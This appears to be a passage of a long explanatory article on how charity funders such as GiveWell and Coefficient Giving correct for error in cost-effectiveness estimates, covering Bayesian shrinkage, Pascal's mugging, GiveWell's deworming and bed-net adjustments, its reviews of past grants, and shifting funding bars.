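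Some evidence about the real spread comes from *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (2023), for which the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours collected 14 datasets covering health, education, climate and other areas. The standard deviation ranged from 0.4 orders of magnitude for ways of getting people to vote to 1.13 for public health measures in the UK. In DCP2, a 2006 survey of about a hundred health programs in poor countries, it was 0.96. The top 2.5 percent of those programs appeared to do 52 times as much good per dollar as the median program and 11 times as much as the mean.

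But these are spreads of estimates, which include errors as well as real differences. If half of the variance in the DCP2 figures came from error, the true spread would be about 0.68, and every estimate should move halfway to the median on a logarithmic scale. Deworming would fall from 333 years of healthy life per $1,000 to about 41. That may still be too high, because GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* reported major errors in the figure, and the people who produced it confirmed them. For malaria nets, the DCP2 figure was 90 years of healthy life per $1,000, and GiveWell's 2022 estimate was equivalent to about 6. The drop was fifteenfold, and 80,000 Hours attributes most of it to errors in the original estimates and some to the best opportunities having been used up.

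Giving What We Can's *Estimating the Effectiveness of DCP2* (2012) left this error out when it simulated what further research of this kind might discover. The simulation used a log-normal distribution, because the logarithms of the DCP2 figures roughly formed a bell curve, and assumed that the researchers measured every program accurately. The group estimated that funding the research would gain 89 years of healthy life per dollar, about 270 times as many as the best program on the list. The group acknowledged that allowing for error would reduce this result significantly, but expected the research to remain very competitive.

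80,000 Hours guesses that the top 2.5 percent of measurable programs in a field are 3 to 10 times better than the mean, rather than the 8 to 20 times found in the data. It adds a factor of 2 to 10 for work that nobody can measure in advance, such as research and lobbying, but bases that factor mostly on impression. The datasets almost never include such work, so they can't provide a prior for the speculative grants where the correction matters most.

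### Fat tails

Ord argued that the cost-effectiveness of health programs is "demonstrably not log normal", though he considered the log-normal distribution a useful approximation. A log-normal quantity is always positive, but some programs do harm. Of the American social programs that 80,000 Hours examined, 19 percent had negative estimated benefits. A program that saves as much money as it costs also doesn't fit, because its net cost is zero and its cost-effectiveness is therefore infinite, though the total good it does is still finite. Karnofsky answered that normal and log-normal distributions were more reasonable for extinction risks and Pascal's mugging than Ord seemed to think, and that most of his own arguments didn't depend on them.

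The shape of the distribution does matter for extreme estimates, however. Suppose that the true values of 99 percent of projects have a standard deviation of 1, those of the other 1 percent have a standard deviation of 10, and the error is 1 in both cases. An estimate of 2 almost certainly belongs to an ordinary project, and it shrinks to 1. An estimate of 10 is practically impossible for an ordinary project, so it almost certainly belongs to an unusual one and shrinks only to 9.9. Under a single normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, it would shrink to 5. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) uses a mixture of this kind.

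In an A/B test, a company tries out a change to its product on a random group of users. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, used figures based on tests at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where most changes do very little and a few do a great deal. Their results imply that an apparent improvement of 0.054 percent should shrink to 0.01 percent, while one of 0.081 percent should shrink only to 0.05 percent. The second result is about one and a half times as large as the first before the correction, but five times as large after it. A normal prior with a similar mean and variance would keep about 40 percent of each, which is too much for the smaller result and too little for the larger one. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, found that a few big experiments work best unless the distribution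 of true effects has very fat tails, in which case a company should try more ideas.

This seems to favor funders who take extraordinary estimates seriously, but it depends on the errors having thin tails. Errors do have thin tails in an A/B test with millions of randomly assigned users. They may not in estimates for speculative grants, because one bad assumption can throw an estimate off by many orders of magnitude.

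The discount on large estimates changes if the example is reversed. All true values now have a standard deviation of 1, while the errors have a standard deviation of 1 in 99 percent of estimates and 10 in the rest, where someone has made a serious mistake. An estimate of 2 still shrinks to 1, but an estimate of 10 almost certainly contains a serious mistake and shrinks to 0.1 instead of 9.9. A funder couldn't tell which situation applied by studying the estimates, because they have exactly the same distribution in both. It would have to find out how some of the projects turned out, or at least check the most surprising estimates independently.

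### Planning to refuse a mugger

A funder who expects to be too optimistic might decide in advance to turn down offers that will look good at the time. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell explores this in a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal has lost his wallet and is pleased with the bargain. His friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers preys on people like him, and asks how he plans to respond tomorrow.

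If Pascal could judge each mugger's honesty perfectly from the evidence, his best plan would be to accept every offer with a positive expected gain. But he may misjudge probabilities as small as 10<sup>−16</sup>. Arnauld starts with a case in which half the muggers have a 10<sup>−16</sup> chance of being honest, the other half have a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart at all. Whatever he guesses, the real chance is the average, about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. A mugger then promises enough happy days that handing over the wallet seems to bring a 50 percent profit. If Pascal guesses the higher probability, the offer is really worth only 0.75 of a wallet. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as many days for the deal to look as good, and the offer is really worth 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more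 honest and accept the ones who seem less honest.

Pascal objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and keep to the average. Arnauld agrees, but replies that in real life Pascal can judge people's honesty to some extent, so he should adjust his opinion somewhat, though he may misjudge by how much.

Arnauld's second model is more realistic because its errors are equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor. As with Srinivasan's point, such errors lead to overestimates on average. The true probabilities center on 10<sup>−16</sup> with a spread of two orders of magnitude, and Pascal's error has a spread of three orders of magnitude. According to Arnauld, Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10<sup>−12</sup> by 225, so he would refuse a hundredfold return but not a thousandfold one.

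That discount appears to be a miscalculation. Expected value depends on the mean, which is about 10<sup>−11.6</sup> with these spreads, rather than the median, which falls to about 10<sup>−14.8</sup>. The mean is slightly higher than Pascal's own estimate, so he should accept the hundredfold return. He would have reason to refuse it only if he put the mugger's chance of being honest at about 1 in 300 million or higher.

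Arnauld's more general conclusions still hold. Pascal should scale down surprisingly high estimates and scale up surprisingly low ones. The discount in this model is always finite, so a large enough promise will always get the wallet, and planning ahead only changes how large it has to be. Arnauld thinks the lesson is more useful for people choosing between nets against deadly fevers and "magical machines" that might help far more people. Nobody is adjusting the stakes to exploit them, and they may well systematically overestimate tiny probabilities. But to justify a discount, a funder needs to know the size and direction of the errors in its estimates and how they compare with the prior, not just that the errors exist.

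### When there is no data for a prior

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who later worked at Open Philanthropy, called the Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse "straightforward" in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. Christian Smith, who ran GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses for much of his time there, strongly disagrees. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, he accepts that the remedy may work very well for an organization with many past estimates and precise measurements of the actual results. Most funders have neither, and many of the causes they consider are new.

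He therefore calls the remedy a wrong-way reduction, the writer David Chapman's term for a solution to a hard problem that seems simple but requires something people don't usually have. In this case they lack a well-founded prior, and finding one may be harder than solving the original problem. Assuming that all outcomes are equally likely doesn't help, he argues, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution".

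Christian Smith tries to estimate the chance that someone will develop a working computer emulation of a human brain in his lifetime. He first guesses 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000. These guesses span two orders of magnitude, and he has not yet considered what the technology would be worth or whether a grant could affect it. He calls such figures hazy probabilities, and thinks that when people combine many of them, some causes will look promising only because of ignorance or error.

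He also objects to Karnofsky's informal version. If Karnofsky had a prior in his head, he could sketch it and do the calculation, even if the prior was poorly justified. If he can't, he is using ordinary critical thinking, and calling it a Bayesian adjustment makes it sound more rigorous than it is. Karnofsky worried that a written prior would omit much of what he knew. That explains why he didn't trust a formal calculation, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to trust the informal one.

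The objection is strongest for speculative grants. In the table for the claim of 10<sup>10</sup>, plausible-looking spreads give corrected values from 7 to 830 million, and nobody has the data to choose between those spreads. The objection is weaker in global health, where researchers have measured some results. A funder could also run the calculation with several priors and rely on the result only when the same grant comes out ahead under all of them.

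Christian Smith offers no formula of his own, but suggests being more skeptical of models outside the conditions in which people have tested them and more confident in grants that look good under several different models. He also recommends funding projects with observable effects, because observing those effects is how people find out where a model stops working.

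## GiveWell's adjustments and its checks on past grants

GiveWell makes its skeptical corrections to a model's inputs, one at a time. Most of its models combine the size of a problem, the cost of reaching people and the share of the problem that a program removes. Staff then adjust the estimate for side benefits, waste and the reactions of other funders. They express the result as a multiple of a benchmark, which is roughly the good done by giving the same money as cash to very poor people. A program rated 10x does ten times as much good per dollar.

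### Deworming, from trial to final figure

The case for deworming rests on the Kenyan school trial mentioned earlier, by the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer. Later surveys suggest that children who received the pills earned about 10 percent more per year as adults. GiveWell counts only 13 percent of that effect, which reduces the estimated gain from 10 percent to 1.3 percent. It does this because nobody has replicated the result elsewhere, and because the gain looks implausibly large beside the trial's modest effects on outcomes such as years of schooling.

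GiveWell did not calculate the 13 percent from a formula, but Amodei's formula shows how much skepticism it implies. If the prior is normal and centered on no effect, a funder who keeps 13 percent of a trial's result is treating the trial's typical error as 2.6 times the typical size of a true effect.

GiveWell also corrected its assumption that the income gain from deworming lasted 40 years without declining. In 2022, McGuire, Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute pointed out that this conflicted with the trial's data, in which successive surveys put the gain in earnings at about 26, 7 and 4 percent. They first calculated that allowing for this decline would make deworming 60 to 70 percent less cost-effective, then reduced that figure to 10 to 30 percent after Alex Cohen of GiveWell argued for a higher starting value. GiveWell eventually lowered its cost-effectiveness estimate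 by about 10 percent, giving equal weight to no decline and to a decay rate of 3 percent. The average income gain is then a little under 1.2 percent.

A trial result also has to apply where the money will be spent, a requirement researchers call external validity. Children with few worms have less to gain from treatment. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (2024) reports that staff were unsure how cost-effective deworming still was in Kenya and India, because worms had become less common there.

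The last large correction accounts for what would have happened without the grant. Since 2013, GiveWell has given about $10 million to the charity Evidence Action to help Indian states run a national deworming day. Coverage in five states rose from about 55 percent to about 80 percent within three years, according to government data. Crediting the charity with the whole increase would give a cost-effectiveness of 25x, according to GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on these grants. But coverage might have risen anyway, and Evidence Action's surveys didn't match the government's figures. After allowing for both problems, GiveWell's best guess is 8x, with a range from 2x to 16x.

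That range covers only doubts about coverage. If higher incomes account for nearly all of the benefit, accepting the Kenyan result in full would raise the 8x to about 60x, while keeping 5 percent of it instead of 13 would lower the figure to about 3x. The judgment about replication therefore affects the estimate more than all the doubts about coverage do. GiveWell (2026) nevertheless ranks revisiting the income effect below its other research questions, and left the effect unchanged when it reviewed the Indian grants.

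During a public dispute over the deworming evidence, GiveWell (2015) argued that there is a good case for funding the pills despite substantial doubt about whether they work, because they are so cheap. This resembles the argument Karnofsky criticized, in which high stakes make up for a weak claim. But the possible benefits of deworming are limited, so an advocate can't offset the doubt by claiming that the pills raise incomes a millionfold.

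There are also reasons for skepticism besides doubt about replication. SoGive, a group that analyzes charities, spent about 200 hours on the question and lowered its estimate to between 6 and 10 times the value of cash. Its main worry was that part of what healthier workers gain may come from taking jobs and income from others. A second trial could reproduce the Kenyan result and still have this problem, because it would again compare people who gained with people who may have lost out.

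### Additions as well as deductions

GiveWell discounts the trial results for other programs much less. It adjusts the findings on seasonal malaria drugs only slightly, because several well-conducted trials agree, and it keeps 74 percent of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements. GiveWell has published a simplified calculation for malaria nets in Uganda that shows the remaining steps.

Reaching one child under five costs $22 and gives the equivalent of two years of full protection. About 0.6 percent of these children would otherwise die of malaria each year, and nets prevent 51 percent of those deaths. Multiplying 2 by 0.006 by 0.51 gives one death prevented for every 163 children reached, or about $3,600 per death. Staff then make these adjustments:

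| Adjustment | Best guess | 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented among older people | +15% | +10% to +25% |
| Higher incomes later in life | +71% | +37% to +102% |
| Other benefits and drawbacks | +38% | +26% to +51% |
| Problems specific to the charity, such as waste | −4% | −10% to 0% |
| Other funders moving their money elsewhere | −33% | −58% to −14% |
| **Final cost-effectiveness** | **18x** | **7x to 27x** |

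The additions outweigh the deductions, so the adjustments raise the estimate overall rather than discount it. In this example, waste barely matters, and the reaction of other funders matters far more. If a donor pays for nets that another funder would have bought, the effect of the donation is whatever that funder does with its money instead.

### The 2023 statement on uncertainty and its critics

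In 2022, GiveWell held a contest for criticism of its models and received 49 entries. Noah Haber won one of the two $20,000 first prizes for an essay called *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem*. Haber argued that GiveWell was exposed to the optimizer's curse and likely to favor programs with noisy estimates. Haber proposed putting a probability distribution on each input, running thousands of random simulations, and basing decisions on a cautious result such as the 20th percentile, the value that 80 percent of the simulations exceed.

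When it announced the prizes, GiveWell acknowledged that it adjusted for uncertainty ad hoc and had never fully addressed the problem. In December 2023, it responded that it would keep correcting individual inputs, test more routinely how much the results depend on each one, and give more attention to considerations outside the model. It rejected applying a single correction to the final figure.

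GiveWell objected to Haber's rule mainly because it would correct the same error twice. Suppose staff have already reduced a program's estimate from 20x to 12x because the evidence is weak. If the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 6, the 20th percentile is about 7x. A second program, with an estimate of 10x and a standard deviation of 1, has a 20th percentile of about 9x. Haber's rule would favor the second program even though GiveWell believes the first does more good on average.

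The rule would penalize speculative grants even more heavily. A project with less than an 80 percent chance of achieving anything has a 20th percentile of zero, however much good it would do if it worked. The rule would therefore protect funders from Pascal's mugging, but it would also exclude most medical research.

GiveWell's answer works only if staff have corrected the inputs. It found cases where they hadn't, and Haber's criticism applies fully to inputs like these. To estimate how much insecticide resistance weakens nets, GiveWell had averaged each country's laboratory tests on mosquitoes. The tests were so noisy that results within a single country often ranged from 0 to 100 percent. As a result, GiveWell was cutting the value of nets by 59 percent in Chad but only 14 percent in neighboring Nigeria. Another model assumed that rotavirus caused 36 percent of young children's diarrhea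 deaths in the Nigerian state of Bauchi but only 2 percent in the Indian state of Bihar. Yet the rotavirus vaccine had cut severe gastroenteritis by 54 percent in an Indian trial.

GiveWell considered replacing all its adjustments with a single correction that shrinks each final estimate toward a prior for that program, as Karnofsky's formula would. It thought this possible in principle but unwise. Staff have some sense of whether a pill could raise someone's income by 10 percent, but much less sense of whether a program could be 20 times as good as cash. A single correction would also leave them with no best guess about the income effect and make them less likely to notice mistakes. If two programs come out at 20x and 10x and the gap seems wrong, GiveWell wants staff to find the input responsible instead of cutting the 20x to 15x.

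Sam Nolan, Hannah Rokebrand and Tanae Rao, who received an honorable mention in the contest, wanted GiveWell to use full probability distributions instead of single best guesses. Critics who took this view argued that distributions would show donors how uncertain GiveWell was and show researchers which inputs most needed work. Neither reason depended on the optimizer's curse. GiveWell partly agreed. It planned to publish 25th and 75th percentiles for the most important inputs and run simple simulations for its top charities, but to keep using spreadsheets and ranking programs by best guess.

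Best guesses can mislead even when each is reasonable. A commenter on the contest results imagined a text message reminder that is worth $2 and costs either $0.10 or $1. Dividing the value by the average cost gives a ratio of 3.6, while averaging the ratios for the two costs gives 11. If the cost is equally likely to be anything from a tenth of a cent to $1, the average ratio is 13.8. Someone who maximizes expected value needs the average of the ratios, which a spreadsheet of best guesses doesn't provide. But the commenter trusted none of the three answers and thought the useful conclusion was to find out what the messages cost.

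Simulations also can't reveal a benefit or harm that the model leaves out, such as the competition for jobs that concerned SoGive. GiveWell cites this as a reason to ask what experts think of a program, whether the qualitative case for it makes sense, and how well its managers have done before. It admits that it has no settled way of weighing the answers. It also can't show that its adjustments bring estimates closer to the truth, because it almost never observes the true values.

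GiveWell has since published percentile ranges with several of its reviews of past grants. It also had staff look for flaws in the models of its four top charities. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (Clark, 2025) lists the four mistakes they found and ten areas that needed more work. Staff thought fixing these could add $5 million to $40 million of grants in 2024, and remove a similar amount, out of about $325 million. They now also use AI for this work, and Cohen said in June 2026 that it had become much better at spotting potential flaws.

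### How much weight the estimate carries

GiveWell (2026) calls its cost-effectiveness analyses "the single most important input" into its recommendations, but says the numbers are extremely rough and "should not be taken literally". Staff use them to find large differences between programs. When two estimates are close, staff rely heavily on other factors, such as an organization's track record.

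The estimates matter most at the funding bar, which GiveWell moves according to how much money it expects to have. The bar was about 10x in September 2025, 8x that November and 6x from May 2026, so a program at 7x that failed in 2025 would pass under the May 2026 bar. The benchmark also no longer matches GiveWell's view of actual cash programs. GiveWell now rates the charity GiveDirectly's cash programs at three to four times the benchmark, so a program at the 6x bar is only 1.5 to 2 times as good as they are.

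In GiveWell's June webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), Cohen described the temptation to treat an estimate of 8x as precise and reject a program because the bar is 10x. His example was New Incentives, which pays parents in northern Nigeria small sums to have their babies vaccinated. Its estimate was around the bar when GiveWell first considered it, and he now thinks rejecting it would have been a mistake.

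GiveWell often uses other information to adjust its estimate. Julie Faller, a program director, described a proposal for a region where disease models estimated many deaths from vaccine-preventable diseases. Good recent surveys showed that most children there were already vaccinated. GiveWell concluded that the models' estimates were probably too high and declined the grant.

### What happened after the grants

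GiveWell began publishing formal reviews of past grants in 2025. The table gives the results for ten programs, in whatever unit GiveWell reported.

| Program | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, payments for vaccination in Nigeria | 4,300 deaths prevented | 7,900 |
| Fortify Health, iron fortification | Not stated here | About twice as cost-effective as forecast |
| Results for Development, pneumonia drugs in Tanzania | 5x | 9x (2x to 13x) |
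| PATH, malaria vaccine in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi | 12x | 14x (12x to 16x) |
| Against Malaria Foundation, nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo | About 25% fewer child deaths | Close to forecast |
| Evidence Action, syphilis tests in Liberia | 14x | 12x (3x to 18x) |
| Evidence Action, iron and folic acid in India | 12x | 8x (3x to 15x) |
| Evidence Action, chlorine dispensers in Africa | About 5 million users | About 2 million |
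| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A in Nigeria | 2,200 deaths prevented | 450 |
| Evidence Action, deworming in India | None made | 8x (2x to 16x) |

The $17 million New Incentives grant did better than expected because enrolling a child cost about $20 instead of the projected $40. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) attributes the lower cost to larger scale, the charity's efforts to save money, and an unexpected fall in the Nigerian currency. The vitamin A program did worse than expected because new data showed that fewer Nigerian children lacked the vitamin and that more of them would have received it without the campaigns. Neither surprise involved the trials whose results GiveWell adjusts for reliability.

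Chlorine dispensers were the most expensive disappointment. In 2022, GiveWell approved about $65 million for tanks of chlorine beside rural water points, so that people could treat the water they collect. Evidence Action installed as many as it had promised, and its own monitoring found 56 percent of people using them, against a forecast of 55 percent. Then a separate study in Kenya found much lower use. In September 2025, GiveWell's *Lookback* on the program provisionally lowered its cost-effectiveness from 7x to 5x. Independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi soon suggested that even 5x was too high. GiveWell's *Following the Data on Dispensers for Safe Water* reports that only about a third as many people used the dispensers as GiveWell had believed. GiveWell did not renew the grant, and Evidence Action is closing the program in Malawi and cutting it to 55 percent of its current reach in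 Uganda.

GiveWell's 2022 model already included a deduction in case the monitoring overstated use, but the deduction was 10 percent when it should have been more than 60 percent. Several small biases had all inflated the measured use. For example, staff departed from the rules for choosing households, and Evidence Action's own employees judged the chlorine level by matching colors on a wheel. Four such biases of 30 percent each would together make a figure nearly three times too high. The contest's other first-prize essay, by Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, had examined this water model, and GiveWell expected its criticisms to change the estimate by 5 to 10 percent.

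For nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo, GiveWell could check the effect on deaths directly. Campaigns reached different provinces at different times, so staff compared children born just after a campaign with those born just before. GiveWell's *Behind the Analysis* reports that the risk of death fell by around a quarter, about what Cohen said GiveWell had expected. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* is more cautious, reporting 16 percent lower mortality among children born in the year after a campaign, with a confidence interval that just includes no effect. It compares this with a prediction of at most 14 percent. The result is close to the prediction in both accounts, but the data are too limited to confirm it precisely.

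### Bias or noise

Nine of these programs had a forecast. GiveWell's later estimates of deaths, users or cost-effectiveness, whichever it reported, are about 12 percent below the forecasts when averaged on a logarithmic scale. The typical miss is a factor of about 2.2 in either direction, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about half the forecast to 1.6 times the forecast. The estimates are clearly noisy, but with this much scatter, nine cases are too few to tell whether GiveWell is too optimistic, too pessimistic or neither. If its forecasts were typically 25 percent too high, it would need roughly 100 reviews to have a good chance of detecting that.

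Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes the nine programs are a random sample. GiveWell picked its first cases partly because they were large or could inform upcoming decisions. The calculation also counts each program equally, although the dispenser grant was nearly four times the size of the New Incentives grant.

The later figures are also estimates. GiveWell corrected its New Incentives review within two weeks of publication, raising its estimate of the deaths prevented by all its funding for the charity from about 27,000 to 45,000. Most of the reviews also update costs and coverage but keep the original assumptions about how well a treatment works. If 13 percent was the wrong share of the deworming result to keep, such a review would miss the mistake, so a factor of 2.2 probably understates the full error.

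The five grants for technical assistance, which pay experts to help governments run health programs, most resemble speculative grants. They went roughly as planned, but GiveWell has little idea how much would have happened without them. It concluded that it had spent too much time on detailed models of how such projects might unfold, and should look more closely at whether a charity has worked well with the government before. Adam Salisbury, who led these reviews, is now considering a grant to help India expand a welfare program. He said in the June webinar that he was talking to officials and hoped to trace the supply chain in person, instead of building a detailed model.

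## Coefficient Giving's funding bar for high-risk grants

GiveWell mostly funds programs it expects to work. Coefficient Giving also funds projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few will succeed on a large enough scale to make up for the rest, an approach called hits-based giving. Karnofsky set out the approach in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, and wrote that the organization was open to funding work with a more than 90 percent chance of failure if the expected value was high enough.

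He compared two hypothetical $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90 percent chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, and he considered them equally promising.

Karnofsky suspected, partly from historical examples, that the best opportunities would often be risky. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on crop yields that helped start the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One such success could outweigh many failures. Karnofsky recognized that these examples may suffer from survivorship bias, since histories rarely mention grants that came to nothing.

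The essay differs sharply from his 2011 rules of thumb, which favored strong evidence over high estimates. He now argued that a funder looking for hits shouldn't insist on strong evidence, expert agreement or good odds, because that would rule out the next Green Revolution. It should ask how important and neglected a problem is, consider the best and worst plausible outcomes, and rely on people who know the field deeply. He admitted that such a funder will often look overconfident and underinformed, and may actually be both.

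A funder that expects most of its grants to fail can't learn much from a failure. If it makes 20 grants, the chance that all of them fail is 12 percent when each has a 10 percent chance of success, and 36 percent when each has only a 5 percent chance. Twenty failures would therefore be only weak evidence that the funder had been too optimistic, and they might take a decade to arrive. The funder needs a test it can apply before it spends the money, which the funding bar provides. The bar also determines how valuable a success must be. If the bar is 1,000x, a project with a 10 percent chance of success must be worth at least 10,000x if it works, and one with a 1 percent chance must be worth at least 100,000x.

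The bar does not adjust for risk. In Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, a grant that is nearly certain to achieve 3,000x and a grant with a 10 percent chance of achieving 30,000x both pass a bar of 2,000x. Any discount for risk is informal. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* says the organization's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to lean toward safer grants.

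### A year of healthy life for $100

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell both write cost-effectiveness as a number followed by an x, but they use different units. For Coefficient Giving, 1x is the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving assumes that a 1 percent raise is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone who earns $500. It values a year of healthy life at $100,000. A grant that provides a healthy year for every $100 spent is therefore worth 100,000 ÷ 100 = 1,000x, and one that does so for every $50 is worth 2,000x.

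Valuing a healthy year at $100,000 is a judgment call. In most studies, people would give up between six months and ten years of income for one more healthy year, which is $25,000 to $500,000 for someone who earns $50,000. Open Philanthropy used $50,000 until November 2021 and then doubled it, partly to stay close to GiveWell's values. The change doubled the estimated value per dollar of grants that add healthy years and didn't affect the estimates for grants that raise incomes.

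The bar applies to global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving doesn't convert farm animal welfare or the far future into this unit, so grants for AI safety don't have to meet the bar.

### Why the bar moves

| Date | Bar | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 100x | Roughly the value of giving cash to very poor people |
| 2019 | About 1,000x | GiveWell had found more programs that beat cash than it could fund |
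| November 2021 | About 1,000x | Health counted for more, but more money was available |
| July 2022 | 1,100x to 1,200x | The stock market had fallen |
| October 2023 | About 2,100x | Assets were down by a third since 2021, catastrophic risks got a larger share, and staff had found better grants |
| December 2025 | About 2,000x | Good Ventures' assets had grown by half, though new causes kept the bar from falling further |
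| July 2026 | About 1,000x | The organization expected much more money in the future |

Coefficient Giving raises the bar when money is scarce or good grants are plentiful, and lowers it in the opposite case. None of these changes came from learning that its estimates were more reliable or less reliable than it had thought. A project with an estimate of 1,500x would have fallen below the bar in December 2025 and cleared it in July 2026 on the same evidence.

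Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains the latest cut. The organization expected that Good Ventures and other donors would give far more in coming years, and that the cheapest ways to save lives would then be harder to find. It therefore wanted to spend more now, which would also give charities time to grow. A secondary reason was that advanced AI, if it goes well, could make the world much richer and so reduce the need for health grants later.

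A lower bar increases spending on some kinds of grants more than others. In the 2021 model that Open Philanthropy used, doubling the money for GiveWell's recommendations reduces the value of the last dollar by 23 percent. For research and advocacy, Open Philanthropy assumed returns closer to logarithmic, where doubling the money halves that value. If the bar falls by half, spending on research and advocacy should therefore about double, while total spending on GiveWell's programs should grow more than sixfold.

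But when donors' wealth falls and the bar rises, the grants with the best evidence take most of the cuts, and speculative grants are less affected. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, the organization had tentatively planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022, but gave $350 million after the stock market fell. In 2023 it committed $300 million for the next three years.

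### Rough estimates against a single bar

One of Coefficient Giving's simplified examples is a $350,000 grant to develop a cheap portable scanner that detects lead in paint. For the grant to succeed, regulatory bodies must confirm that the scanner is accurate, and regulators in countries with a serious lead problem must use it and then get lead out of the paint on sale. Staff estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. Their best guess is that the grant would reduce the world's lead burden by 0.16 percent, which is worth about 23,000 years of healthy life, a return of 6,500x.

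This estimate is well above every bar the organization has used. But if each of the three probabilities is 1.5 times its true value, the correct figure is about 1,900x, just below the 2025 bar. If each is double its true value, the correct figure is about 800x, which is below the 2026 bar as well.

In 2019, Open Philanthropy looked at 33 of its larger grants in US policy and scientific research, totaling $73 million, for which staff had made estimates of this kind. All 33 were estimated at 100x or more, which was the bar at the time. Only eight, totaling about $32 million, reached 1,000x, and one grant to the research project Target Malaria made up more than half of that money. The dollar-weighted average for all 33 was still slightly above 1,000x, as one would expect if a few very successful grants produce most of the value.

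The organization thought these estimates were probably too high, because program officers usually made them only for grants they already wanted to recommend. Many estimates also left out obvious deductions, such as the chance that the research behind a policy wouldn't replicate. Even so, few of the grants appeared to beat GiveWell's top charities.

In 2021, Open Philanthropy wrote that it wasn't confident that its funding bar, or the estimates it compared with the bar, were within a factor of 2 of the right answer. It thought it should probably hold its own rough estimates to a somewhat higher bar than GiveWell's more careful ones, but it didn't know how much higher and made no formal adjustment.

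Under the correction formula from 2011, rougher estimates could need much larger discounts. Suppose the median project is worth 100x, true values have a spread of half an order of magnitude, and two projects both have estimates of 2,000x. If the typical error in the first estimate is a quarter of an order of magnitude (a factor of about 1.8), its corrected mean is about 1,250x. If the typical error in the second is half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3), its corrected mean is about 620x. The second estimate would have to be about 8,100x to have the same corrected mean as the first. These spreads are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for policy or research grants.

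The bar is also less strict in practice than it sounds. Peter Hickman said that staff don't rely on these estimates alone, and also consider factors such as a group's leadership and track record. In 2023, Open Philanthropy said that its bar constrained individual grants much less than GiveWell's did. Open Philanthropy mostly set annual budgets for programs and tended to defer to program staff within them. About 75 percent of the internal global health and wellbeing spending it projected for 2024 came from budgets it had already promised. The bar mattered most when Open Philanthropy decided whether to start a new program, and its leaders expected to approve some grants they personally thought were below the bar.

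### Estimating each other's grants

In 2022, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each estimated the cost-effectiveness of a sample of the other's grants, and they compared a new set in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports the results. For GiveWell's grants, Coefficient Giving's estimates averaged 1.11 times GiveWell's, almost the same ratio as in 2022. For Coefficient Giving's own grants, the ratio rose from 1.27 in 2022 to about 3 in 2025.

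The estimates for GiveWell's grants agree closely because two differences roughly cancel. GiveWell discounts trial results more heavily, as in its deworming estimate, but it also counts side benefits, such as higher incomes later in life, that Coefficient Giving usually omits. Coefficient Giving's own grants depend more on judgments about whether a campaign will change a policy and how long the change will last. Small disagreements about these can produce a threefold difference. An analyst who gives a reform a 10 percent chance of passing and expects it to last 15 years will arrive at an estimate three times as high as one who assumes 5 percent and 10 years.

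Coefficient Giving uses a "fudge factor" to compare its estimates with GiveWell's. It was 1.18 after the first exercise and 1.6 after the second, which gave equal weight to both organizations' researchers. Coefficient Giving didn't publish the calculation, but simple averaging reproduces both numbers. When GiveWell rates one of its own grants at 1, Coefficient Giving rates it at 1.11, for an average of 1.055. When Coefficient Giving rates one of its own grants at 1, GiveWell rates it at one third, for an average of 0.667. Dividing 1.055 by 0.667 gives 1.58, or about 1.6. With the 2022 ratio of 1.27, the same steps give 1.18.

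On this reading, Coefficient Giving discounts the value of its own grants by a third when it compares them with GiveWell's. The discount is the same for every grant, however speculative, so it resembles the flat discounts that Karnofsky rejected in 2011 and doesn't affect how Coefficient Giving's own grants rank against each other. It has a better basis than most flat discounts, though, because it comes from a second group of analysts looking at actual grants.

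The exercise can't show which funder is right, because neither compared its estimates with the grants' results. Both could also be wrong in the same direction. The two organizations have similar methods and a shared history. In 2023, GiveWell's chief executive sat on Open Philanthropy's board, and Cari Tuna sat on GiveWell's. Their agreement about GiveWell's grants is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated funders.

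The increase from 1.27 to 3 is also hard to interpret. Coefficient Giving notes that different researchers looked at different grants each time, and it couldn't trace the increase to a few causes. It concluded that the 2022 figure was probably too small. That may be right, but the second sample may also have contained more speculative grants, or GiveWell's second group of researchers may have been more skeptical than the first.

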